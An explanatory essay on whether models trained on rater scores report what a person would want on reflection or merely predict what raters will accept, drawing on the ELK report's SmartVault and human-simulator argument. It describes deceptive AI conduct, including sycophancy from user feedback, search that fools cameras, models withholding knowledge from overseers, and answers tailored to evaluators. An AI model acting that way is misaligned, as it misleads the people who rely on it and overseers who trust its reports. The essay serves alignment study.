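# Models that predict rater approval when asked what a person would want on reflection

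## What it means to say what a person would want on reflection

A language model can answer questions about what a person wants, and it can attempt the harder question of what that person would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. Developers shape the answers partly through scores from paid workers, users or other models. A model that learns from these scores may give the answer its scorers would accept as the person's considered preference instead of its own best estimate of that preference. The two answers are the same on most questions, so the substitution is easy to miss. When they differ, anyone who relies on the model gets the scorers' idea of what the person would want.

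Suppose Ana, a fifty-one-year-old surveyor, has a father who can no longer live alone. She now says she wants to keep her job and look after him herself in the evenings. But in letters to an old friend, she writes that the three months she spent nursing her mother are the one stretch of her adult life she would not trade, that she stays at the firm mostly out of habit, and that she has checked twice how long her savings would last. A careful reader would conclude that Ana, after long thought, would leave the job to care for her father. Someone then gives a model the letters and asks what Ana would want if she thought it through. The people who score the model's answers tend to accept a different answer as sensible, that she would keep the job and arrange paid care.

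Ana's stated preference, what she says she wants now, is to keep the job and cover the evenings herself. Her reflective preference is what she would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over in conditions she would herself trust. As far as the letters show, that is to leave the job. The trust condition excludes a conclusion she reaches after a week without sleep, or while her brother is shouting at her over the phone. The raters accept a third answer, paid care. A rater is whoever scores the model's answers in training, and the target person is the person the question is about, here Ana.

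The answer raters approve of may not be what they want for themselves. A rater who would quit her own job tomorrow might still give a low rating to "Ana would leave", because it seems rash to say that about a stranger. The model predicts which statement about Ana the rater will accept.

The reflective preference is also different from what would be good for Ana. Leaving might damage her pension and her back, and she might still want to leave knowing that. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes this distinction in a list of things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those shown in behavior), informed preferences, interests or values. Informed preferences, which are what someone would want if they were rational and informed, are the closest to Ana's reflective preference.

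### When Ana scores the answer herself

Often the target person is also the rater. Suppose Ana asks a chat assistant what she would want on reflection, and it answers, "I think you would leave the job." She reads this at eleven at night after a call with the bank, the answer frightens her, and she gives it a thumbs-down. Even if nobody knows Ana better than she does, her rating doesn't settle whether the answer is right, because she hasn't done the reflecting. The rating records her reaction that night, which may differ from what she would want after long thought.

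She does have advantages over a paid stranger. She knows things that never got into the letters, and a claim that is badly wrong about her will probably sound wrong to her. But she also has a stake that the stranger lacks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It endorsed users' doubts, fed their anger and urged impulsive acts. The update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The company suspected that several changes together caused the problem, so the episode does not show the effect of the clicks alone. It also concerned ordinary chats, not statements about what a user would want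 on reflection. Still, if users reward agreement with their present mood, it would be odd if they stopped when the answer predicts their own considered view.

### How raters' judgments become training

This matters mainly because training uses the scores to change the model. OpenAI describes the usual training sequence. Developers begin with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tune it on ideal responses that humans or existing models have written. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The scores combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

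Raters' judgments can enter at each stage. If someone writes an ideal response to the question about Ana, the writer's own idea of what Ana would want goes straight into the training data. More commonly, raters compare answers. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the standard arrangement, in which a human annotator picks one of two answers the model gave to a question. Good comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers use them to train a second model, called a reward model, that learns from the raters' choices and then scores outputs in the raters' place.

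Developers can also use a language model instead of a person to judge responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how, and reproduces an influential prompt for the purpose. Under this prompt, the judge is to compare two responses for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard their length and order. In a related method from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the model critiques and revises its own answers using a set of written principles, so that human feedback is not the only guide (Fortune, 2026).

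Ana's own conclusion plays no part in the reward model's training or its later scores, because nobody ever had it. A worker who is given her question sees forty pages of letters and two short answers. The worker skims and picks paid care because it sounds like what a responsible adult would decide. From this choice and thousands like it, the reward model can learn that answers that keep the income and bring in professionals tend to win. It later scores answers about other people's fathers by the same pattern.

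The scores are also an unreliable record of what the raters themselves think. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes an annotator who rated a prompt asking for graphic animal abuse at 6 and a milder version of it at 100, a pattern that fits no coherent set of values. Other ratings in the paper reflect a real but unsettled view, or one the annotator put together on the spot from whatever feature stood out. A worker with no settled opinion about Ana's father could easily produce a rating of that last kind. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that training on feedback treats deep moral commitments and superficial tastes alike. A click for paid care counts the same whether it comes from a conviction about women who give up careers or from a liking for tidy answers.

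Reward models then add errors of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four of them, along with language models acting as judges, on responses altered to carry a particular bias, such as vagueness or extra structure. Both favored the altered responses at rates that differed systematically from human preferences. Even on structure, where the reward models came closest to people, they were off by about 15%. The paper did not test claims about what anyone would want on reflection. It matters for Ana because "what the rater accepts" may mean what a reward model accepts, which is not quite what the worker with the forty pages would have accepted either.

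### Why there is no answer key

People can check much of what models learn, for example by seeing whether a program runs or what the weather turns out to be. But Ana will probably never do the long thinking that would allow such a check. She will decide within a few weeks, with her employer pressing for an answer, and her decision will be weak evidence of what she would have concluded in better conditions. If she keeps the job, she may prefer it, be afraid about money, or never have seriously considered leaving. Gabriel makes the general point about revealed preferences that any stretch of behavior fits many different goals, and that behavior is informative only about choices people actually face.

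Asking Ana directly only partly solves this problem. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell point out that people answer quickly and with familiar biases, that they lack relevant knowledge, and that some questions need more thinking than a person can do in the time available. They also suggest that "Do you prefer A or B?" may get a less accurate answer than the same question asked in light of a particular argument. Ana could easily give different answers on the same afternoon to "Would you keep the job?" and "Would you keep the job, given that your savings would last four years and his doctor expects two?"

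Irving and Askell's proposed standard is the answer a person would give if their biases were pointed out and they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call the end state reflective equilibrium. The definition is clear enough, but nobody can run the procedure on an actual person and record the result. Irving and Askell also say it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for real humans, so there may be no fact about what a person would want on reflection.

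Even without that doubt, somebody has to choose which facts are relevant and what counts as thinking well. Gabriel observes that following informed preferences means applying a corrective lens to observed preferences, which makes the approach "no longer strictly empiricist". Two careful people could read Ana's letters, agree on what every sentence means and still correct her preferences in different ways. A rater who marks "she would leave" as wrong is therefore comparing it with his own reconstruction of Ana, which he may have made in a minute or two, rather than with the truth.

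### Why developers want such reports anyway

The simpler targets have well-known problems. An AI system that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that developers in practice rely heavily on people's choices, including their clicks, although those choices may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive. A preference is adaptive when a person's circumstances have led them to want less. Ana may say "evenings" because it has never occurred to her that someone in her position is allowed to stop working.

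An estimate of what a person would want on reflection could be used as a training target. Irving and Askell describe a plan in which developers ask people many questions about what they want, train a model of their values on the replies, and then optimize an AI system against that model. By "values" they mean what drives people's choices, "suitably corrected by reflection". People cannot give the corrected answers directly, so a model that could estimate them would supply what the plan is missing. But if the estimates are really predictions of what raters will accept, the developer would be optimizing the system for rater approval while calling it reflective preference.

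The other use is acting for someone. If Ana is on a plane and a care agency wants a deposit by Friday, the assistant that handles her mail needs some view of what she would want. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, asks the model to attend to a user's final goals and long-term wellbeing as well as the immediate request. It accepts reliance on the model that the person "would endorse on reflection". It also tells the model not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, to respect the user's right to decide matters within their own life, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

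That second set of instructions limits how a report may be used. A good estimate that Ana would leave her job is a reason to hold off on the deposit or to raise the idea with her when she lands, but not to send her resignation. Gabriel also argues that a person with full information and good reasoning could still want to hurt themselves or others, so a system that acts on informed preferences would still need limits on what it may do.

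### Faithful report and approval prediction

A model answering the question about Ana could follow either of two policies, where a policy is a general way of getting from questions to answers. In a faithful report, the model gives its best estimate of the target person's reflective preference. In approval prediction, the model gives an answer because it expects the rater to accept that answer as the target person's reflective preference.

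Neither definition requires the answer to be correct. A faithful report can be wrong if the letters are misleading, and approval prediction can be right by luck. The two differ in what the answer depends on. If the letters showed that Ana dreads nursing and loves surveying, the faithful report would change to match, but approval prediction would change only if the raters would notice the difference. If the letters stayed the same and the raters were replaced with people who had all nursed a parent, approval prediction might change, but the faithful report would not.

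A model can also predict approval without intending to deceive. Irving and Askell point out that an AI system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from which answers humans call best. Such a model would not be hiding a better estimate of Ana's wishes.

The policies agree on ordinary questions. When a model is asked whether Ana would want to know that two of her father's medicines interact badly, or whether she would want her pension form in before the deadline, any sensible rater will accept "yes", which is also the best estimate of what she would want. Raters have parents and deadlines too, and much of what anyone wants on reflection is what nearly everyone wants.

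*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models prefer the response that suits a particular user, which gives a rough sense of how well general taste predicts individual preferences. Without any information about the user, the models chose correctly 70–75% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. The paper attributes this to overlap between individual and general preferences, such as those for clear structure and usable advice. When the user's actual criteria were provided, accuracy rose by more than 20 points, to between 97.78% and 99.09%. These figures measure fit to users' stated needs, and the overlap could be larger or smaller for what users would want on reflection.

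When the two policies give the same answer, they earn the same score, so training on those questions cannot favor one over the other. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same problem for questions of fact, where a model may become a "human simulator" that answers with what a human observer would believe instead of what the model itself has worked out. The two policies give different answers to the question about Ana's job, and the raters give paid care the higher score.

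## The human simulator problem in eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues studied the problem using a much simpler question than Ana's: whether a diamond is still in its vault. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future AI systems with human interests, published their report in December 2021. The question has a definite right answer, but it is hard to get a model to give that answer when the people who train it can't check.

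### The vault and its camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building with enough sensors and moving parts to stop sophisticated robberies. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery, so an AI system works it for him. One component, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge how good the outcome looks in the predicted footage, without having to understand the actions. Developers train a model on these judgments, and the system then searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted footage the model rates highly.

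Some of the sequences stop the robber. Others let him take the diamond while the camera keeps showing it, or leave a convincing fake on the pedestal. All of these look equally good on camera, so the search doesn't favor the sequences that protect the real diamond. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would keep working against a system whose plans nobody can understand. They also dislike the idea of owners having to buy more and more sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

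If a robber is going to cover the camera with a picture, the predictor can forecast the footage correctly only if the picture figures somewhere in its calculations. In that sense the predictor has information about the tampering that the footage doesn't show, and this is the latent knowledge that the report aims to elicit. The report proposes adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in plain language. The owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and reject every plan for which the answer is no, without knowing how the tampering works.

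The reporter has to learn from people's answers, which are reliable only when people understand what happened. So Christiano and colleagues suppose that a weak AI runs the vault during this part of the training. People can follow what it does, and its tampering with the camera is clumsy enough for anyone to notice. The developers train the reporter on these easy cases and hope that it will still answer truthfully when a much stronger system runs the vault.

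### Two reporters

To test that hope, the report assumes for simplicity that the predictor and the human labelers each reason with a Bayes net, a network of linked variables in which fixing some values changes the probabilities of the others. The predictor's variables may be very fine-grained, such as what occupies each point (x, y, z) in space. A person has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

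The direct translator starts from the predictor's finished calculations. It computes a value for each variable in the person's network from the predictor's relevant variables. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the person's categories that point belongs to. It then uses the person's variables to answer the question as the person would.

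The human simulator ignores almost everything the predictor has worked out. It takes the footage so far, the actions and the predicted footage, and uses a model of how a person draws conclusions from them to assign a value to each variable in the person's network. It then answers from those values. In the report's terms, the simulator fills in what the human *would* believe after seeing the footage and the actions, rather than what the human *should* believe, as the translator does.

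The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, its account of a contest held after the report, illustrates the difference with a robber who puts up a screen in front of the camera. The screen plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. On his first attempt the screen takes a second to go up, on the next half a second, then a quarter. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, so the camera never records it going up. Each time, someone asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

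| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robbery | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Screen goes up slowly, diamond stolen | The screen going up, then the diamond | No | No |
| Screen goes up between frames, diamond stolen | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | No |

The ninth and tenth robberies are nearly identical, and the translator gives the same answer for both. The simulator's answer changes because a person watching the footage would catch the ninth and miss the tenth. If the owner used the simulator to check plans, every plan with a slow screen would fail and every plan with a fast one would pass, so the search would again favor tampering that fools people.

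In Ana's case, approval prediction corresponds to the human simulator, and a faithful report to the direct translator. The footage corresponds to what the rater takes in while skimming forty pages of letters.

### Why the training data cannot decide

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. For a training case *x*, *h*(*x*) is the human labeler's answer and *t*(*x*) is the answer that follows from what the predictor has computed. The human simulator outputs *h*(*x*) by construction, so it matches every label. The direct translator outputs *t*(*x*). In the easy cases, the labeler understands what happened and the predictor represents it correctly, so *h*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) and the translator matches every label too.

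The two reporters therefore get the same score, as the two policies did on ordinary questions about Ana, and adding more easy cases would not separate them. Cases where the labeler is fooled would separate them, but the labels in those cases are wrong, so training on them rewards the simulator for copying the mistake. Christiano and colleagues remark that the simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", since a human did produce them.

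The argument also applies to language models. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), a lay account of the report, starts from a language model whose answer is that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A trainer can mark that answer wrong and "nothing happens" right, and grade answers to many other questions the same way. If the trainer makes no mistakes, the marks fit the rule "tell the truth" and the rule "tell the questioner what he believes is true" equally well.

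Even if the simulator fits the labels as well as an honest reporter does, training won't necessarily produce it. The outcome depends on which solutions training tends to find, and the report leaves this open because of its method. The researchers play a game in which a builder proposes a way of training and a breaker looks for a plausible situation in which it fails. One such situation is enough to reject the proposal, because they want methods that still work for systems much more capable than people. They concede that real models are messier than Bayes nets, but see no reason why this would make an honest reporter easier to get. The report shows that this kind of training can go wrong, but doesn't estimate how often it would.

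Some experimental evidence favors the translator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors without ever seeing the correct answers. One explanation is that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and the truth is sometimes simpler than the weaker model's mistakes. But the strong model kept other errors, and Harris and colleagues expect it to keep those that follow a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user. "Say what a sensible person would do" looks like that kind of rule, so the strong model's success may not carry over to Ana's case.

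### The intended and instrumental policies

Christiano had described the same choice earlier in 2021, before the vault example. He imagined training an AI both to make money for him and to answer questions about the world. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, he wants it to mention the merger when he asks. He trains it to answer using questions that people can answer reliably. He called answering honestly, to the best of the model's ability, the "intended policy". The "instrumental policy" gives whatever answers get a low loss, so it is honest only as long as honest answers do.

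The instrumental policy is a broader category than the human simulator because the labels need not come from people. Approval prediction is one form of instrumental policy.

Christiano noted that many optimists about AI alignment expect a capable enough model to learn the intended policy, because answering well seems so natural to learn. Apart from mistakes in the labels, his main reason for doubt was that a model that has to deal with people must already be able to predict them, and it could reuse that ability to predict the labels. To answer honestly, it would also need a translation from its own concepts into human language, which might be long and complicated.

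He illustrated the argument with made-up figures. Suppose the model's picture of the world takes a trillion bits to specify, the honest translation another 10,000, and an instruction to output the predicted human answer only 1,000. A learning process that favors shorter descriptions would then choose the instrumental policy because of a 9,000-bit difference, a tiny fraction of the total. He later wrote that he wasn't very confident that the honest policy is more complicated. He also sketched a way to cancel the instrumental policy's advantage. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up post written after work with him, found numerous problems with the sketch and ways to patch some of them.

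### Simulators that do not think like people

Training compares the reporter's answers with labels, so a reporter can do well with any procedure that gets from the footage to the labels without using the predictor's knowledge. Such a reporter could reason in its own concepts and have no aim of pleasing anyone, though the name "human simulator" has misled some readers into imagining a model that wants to look good or copies human thinking step by step. The reporter would still fail on the hard cases, because it never learned to look up the answer the predictor has already worked out.

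Christiano and colleagues try to improve the labels and arrive at simulators quite unlike any actual person. Suppose a trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool other humans, and then labels the results herself, knowing what she did. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses a person could find. She thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9, while the people watching check 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the watchers gets the answer wrong, and the direct translator gets it right.

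Unfortunately, a better simulator reasons from the same human understanding of the world far more thoroughly than any watcher. It checks all hundred weaknesses, so it catches number 9 too. It matches the translator on the training data and fails only later, when the vault's AI finds an attack that depends on something no human knows, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under innocent-looking conditions.

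The report then considers having AI assistants teach the humans more science before they write the labels, and the breaker responds with a model that simulates the better-educated humans. The researchers eventually imagine people adopting whatever model of the world predicts best. Such a model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could no longer use it to answer their original question. The report calls the task of matching the model's concepts to human ones ontology identification, and treats it as the crucial remaining part of the problem.

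In Ana's case, the same escalation could mean replacing the hurried worker with a panel of experienced social workers who read every letter twice. Their ratings would probably be much better, and a model trained on them would be more useful. But the model could still be simulating the panel, and it would then go wrong wherever the letters support a conclusion about Ana that the panel would not reach.

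### A formal version of the argument

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the argument as theorems. It describes training with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables affect which others, what the AI system can observe when it answers, and what its score depends on. In the paper's running example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports don't include sunshine. The developers can't observe it either, so the score for an answer about sunshine cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone.

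They define an honest answer as the one the system itself finds most probable. If *Y* is the variable in question and *o* is everything the system observes, the answer *y* is honest when

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | *o*) for every alternative *y′*,

where the probabilities are the system's own. The evaluator also has a most probable value for *Y*, based on what it can observe, and gives a score of 1 to an answer that matches this value and 0 to any other. A system that always answers with the evaluator's best guess is an "evaluation simulator". Friedl and colleagues prefer this term to "human simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person.

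Their first theorem on this covers evaluators whose mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern. In that case, every system that is fully capable at the training task becomes the evaluation simulator. The second covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it. If the training method doesn't favor any one of the systems that are equally capable in training, it may produce the simulator instead of an honest system. They illustrate this with an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and gets every label right. A model trained on the labels might learn to recognize correct code or to predict the engineer's labels, and the two differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

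The second theorem makes the equal-loss argument exact. It proves that training could produce the simulator, but not how likely this is. It also assumes indifference between solutions, whereas real training methods may favor some over others. The abstract limits the impossibility result to methods that depend "only on agent behaviour", so it might not apply to a method that looks inside the model.

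Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system share one list of variables, and that each question refers to one of them. "Was the sun shining?" does, but "What would Ana want after thinking it over?" may not, given Irving and Askell's doubt about whether the idea of what someone would want on reflection is well defined for real people.

### The problem since 2021

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least to learn why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in its contest and paid prizes for 32 of them, but the contest produced no general solution. ARC then took a different approach to the vault. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish cases where the predictor expects the diamond to "actually" stay put from cases where it expects someone to tamper with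 the cameras. ARC now describes its research as the search for formal explanations of how neural networks produce their behavior. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's returning executive director plans to use such explanations to detect and correct misaligned models.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) still call eliciting latent knowledge a key problem in AI safety. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, they train models to withhold knowledge when the overseer seems not to know the answer, so that others can test methods for eliciting it.

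Harris and colleagues tried telling the model how good its evaluator is. In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. During training, the model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting it, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. The prompt stated the degree of suggestibility. After training, the researchers described an evaluator that could not be swayed at all, a level the model had not seen before. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. It learned to use the description in six of the nine training runs.

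In their other experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles, each with a label naming the slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The original model, before training on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop caused by that training.

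A model that passes the addition test could still be a simulator. If someone tells it that the evaluator is never wrong, it can give the right answer by predicting what the evaluator would say. That may be good enough for sums, where the researchers knew how suggestible each evaluator was because they had set it themselves. To do the same for Ana's question, a developer would need raters whose accuracy about what people want on reflection was already known.

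## How the problem differs when the question is about preferences

Most parts of the vault example have a counterpart in Ana's case.

| In the vault | In Ana's case |
|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is on its pedestal | What Ana would want after learning the facts and thinking them over |
| The camera footage | What a rater takes in from forty pages of letters |
| What the predictor has worked out about the room | What the model has worked out about Ana |
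| Clumsy tampering that anyone would notice | Ordinary questions, such as the one about the pension form |
| A screen that goes up between two frames | A remark on page 31 that a hurried reader misses |
| Direct translator | Faithful report |
| Human simulator | Approval prediction |
| Opening the vault to look | Nothing |

An owner who distrusts the camera can, at least in principle, open the vault and look, but nobody can check Ana's reflective preference this way, because she may never do the thinking that would produce it.

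The reporter's answer also has no effect on where the diamond is, but a prediction about what a person would want can help make itself true. Ana might read that she would leave her job if she thought it through, begin to see herself as someone who would leave, and end up leaving partly for that reason.

### Whether there is anything to report

In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge," Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation. They want answers to questions that people already understand and that someone who knew what was going on could answer unambiguously, such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" They set aside the complexity and incoherence of human values, so even a complete solution to their problem would not necessarily tell us what a person would want on reflection.

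The question of what Ana would want on reflection falls short of the informal tests in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" for whether a model "knew" a better answer. Among other things, the question has to be about something in the real world with observable effects, and the model has to do better at its training task because some part of its calculations tracks that thing. The diamond passes because it affects what the camera shows, but a conclusion that Ana never reaches affects nothing. Her current traits do affect the letters, including how she remembers nursing her mother and why she keeps checking her savings. A model that predicted her letters well would have to pick up some of this, but it would need a further inference to get from those traits to what she would conclude.

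There are reasons to doubt that the inference has a definite answer. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that what an idealized version of a person would value is ill-suited to be an authoritative standard for what that person should value, at least without strong empirical assumptions, because of problems with circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. If Ana chooses the conditions for her own thinking, she uses the values that the thinking was supposed to examine, which is circular. She could also become passive, waiting for a wiser self's verdict instead of making up her mind.

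The indeterminacy is the most serious of these for a model that has to give an answer. Suppose Ana spends one week reading accounts by people who cared for a parent at home and the next reading pension forecasts, then decides to leave her job. If she had read the forecasts first, she might have settled on shorter hours and grown attached to that plan before she reached the accounts, even though she would trust either order.

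*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes using a language model to help people reflect before they state their preferences. It assumes that in new situations people usually form their preferences through that reflection rather than already having them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people also form preferences through their interactions with AI systems. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that in some choices, such as one between Lisbon and Barcelona, a person may have no preference at all, even though the trip she books will look like one. On this view, Ana has no preference for a model to conceal when it answers "paid care".

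That may be right for some questions, but some answers are still better than others. The woman who wrote those letters wouldn't come to want her father moved two hundred miles away and never visited, whatever order she did her reading in. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similarly blurry concept. They imagine an AI that understands viruses, working for people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to answer that miasma was present, because the pattern people have noticed has a real cause. If someone had poisoned the guests, that answer would be wrong. "What Ana would want on reflection" could be usable in the same way, with clear cases on both sides and blurry ones between them.

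A faithful report is also possible when different routes of reflection lead to different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana would leave on 70 of 100 routes she would trust, cut her hours on 25 and arrange paid care on 5. The best estimate is that she would leave, and a careful answer would add that some routes lead to other choices. If the numbers were 40, 35 and 25, the faithful report would be that the answer depends on how she approaches the question. Approval prediction would produce "paid care" in both cases, as long as the raters' tastes stayed the same. So faithful reporting and approval prediction can give different answers even if Ana's reflection has no single result.

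Models may not be good at recognizing the blurry cases. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested leading models on problems from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions. Some problems had no determinate answer, because information was missing or no solution existed. The models systematically failed to tell these from the others, even when they only had to verify an answer. These were formal problems, not questions about a person, but the results give some reason to expect a model to answer firmly about Ana when the honest answer is "it depends".

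### Handing the question to a later self

Christiano and colleagues leave human values out of the narrow problem, but they have a plan for working out what people want. They hope an AI can keep people safe and let them settle that question later. They think asking the AI directly how good an action's consequences are would go far beyond narrow elicitation, and an appendix to their report sketches an alternative.

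In Ana's case, the process would start with her assistant, M, deciding what to do tonight. Tomorrow's Ana will be slightly different depending on whether M holds her brother's calls until morning or puts them through. Today's Ana asks narrow questions about both versions, such as whether she slept, whether she ate and whether anyone threatened her, and picks the one whose judgment she would rather rely on, H₁. Then H₁ picks H₂ from all the futures M is considering, H₂ picks H₃, and so on for a long time. Any of them may choose another person instead, for example if she expects to die soon. Finally, M takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

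Only today's Ana gives an actual answer. H₁ won't exist until tomorrow and M has to act tonight, so M predicts whom H₁ would pick. After that, M predicts the choices of people it reached through earlier predictions, and it predicts the final verdict too.

Predicting what Ana would say when asked is still better than predicting a rater's verdict on her. A camera can record her answer, and M's predictor learns from recordings of what happened, not from opinions about its answers. Tomorrow, anyone can compare what Ana says with the prediction. But nobody can check the predictions for the futures M did not choose, or for a person thousands of steps down the chain.

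Mistakes could also build up. Suppose each daily choice has one chance in a thousand of passing the decision to someone unsuitable, and nobody undoes the damage. The chance of getting through a year without such a mistake is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk because people already run it. Every day's choices affect who a person will be the next day.

Under the proposal, M only needs to work out that distant people would be unhappy to find themselves powerless, not predict their opinions in detail. That is reason enough to keep them safe and their options open. This may be adequate guidance for an AI that manages resources for decades, but it is much less useful to Ana, whose care agency wants a deposit by Friday. M could ask the agency for another week, but if the agency refuses, the proposal offers little help with the choice itself.

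### Manipulation along the way

The chain also relies on nobody interfering with Ana's judgment, and her narrow questions wouldn't reveal interference. She can tell that tomorrow's Ana has slept and eaten, but perhaps not that a clever talker has changed her mind. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips. Five years later the viewer has decided that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them, and he finds nothing wrong when he looks back over those years.

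Their answer doesn't require anyone to detect the manipulation. The viewer could have seen many other advertisements, and beforehand he had no preference among them. In almost all of those futures he would think the paperclip plan is bad. M should therefore go by what he would conclude across the futures that look equally good to him now, and give little weight to the one where he concludes otherwise. The count of Ana's 100 routes works the same way.

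Averaging can also fail. Christiano and colleagues imagine air that slowly damages people's reasoning, too subtly for an observer to notice. If most possible mixtures of air did this, the average conclusion would reflect the damage. When one situation is closest to the conditions people are adapted to, they would use that situation instead of the average. That seems workable for air, but normal conditions are much harder to identify for a woman deciding whether to leave her job.

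They also want to separate the person who judges a future from the people living in it, so that M gains nothing by making those people easy to please. This matters for reports that help make themselves true. To check the claim that Ana would leave, one would ask what she would conclude if she had never heard it. Her agreement a year after reading it is weaker evidence because, as *Constructive Alignment* also argues, satisfied preferences alone can't show whether a system respected people's choices or shaped what they came to want.

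### From what Ana does to what she wants

To predict what Ana would say after long thought, a model has to infer her goals from her past behavior. Her years of going to the office every weekday are consistent with more than one goal, as Gabriel's point about revealed preferences would suggest.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that more observation alone cannot settle which goals a person has. They describe a person with three objects. The policy π is what she does in each situation. The reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1, according to how much she wants it. The planner *p* turns wants into behavior, with all her biases and habits built in. An explanation of her behavior is any pair (*p*, *R*) for which

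*p*(*R*) = π.

Even if an observer knows a person's behavior π perfectly, any set of goals *R* is compatible with it, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the person wants. Ana's attendance record therefore fits every possible set of goals. Without further assumptions, an assistant that acts for her cannot rule out losing at least half as much value as in the worst possible case.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, but that doesn't solve the problem. Take any sensible pair (*p*, *R*) and define a reversed planner, −*p*, by the rule (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

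(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

The reversed pair produces exactly the same behavior from opposite wants. Ana may like surveying and act sensibly on that, or she may hate surveying and reliably do the reverse of what would suit her. The second explanation takes only slightly longer to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that an explanation's length depends on the language it is written in, and that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is shortest, so they limit their result to languages they consider reasonable. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which no amount of observation can supply.

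People make these assumptions all the time and mostly agree on them. Armstrong argues in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* that language models may have picked them up from what people write. He told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that the chess champion Garry Kasparov had made a weak move against the computer Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When the opponent was Kasparov's young daughter, whom he was trying to encourage, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. Armstrong cautions that a model's words must also refer to the same things in the world as people's words do, and that the model must apply them to new situations as people would.

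A reader who replied to him got the same sensible answers from a later version trained with human feedback, but mostly useless ones from the original model. The feedback may have taught the model to use an understanding it already had, or it may have taught the model which answers people find sensible. In the Kasparov case, it doesn't matter which explanation is correct, because any rater would accept the right answer.

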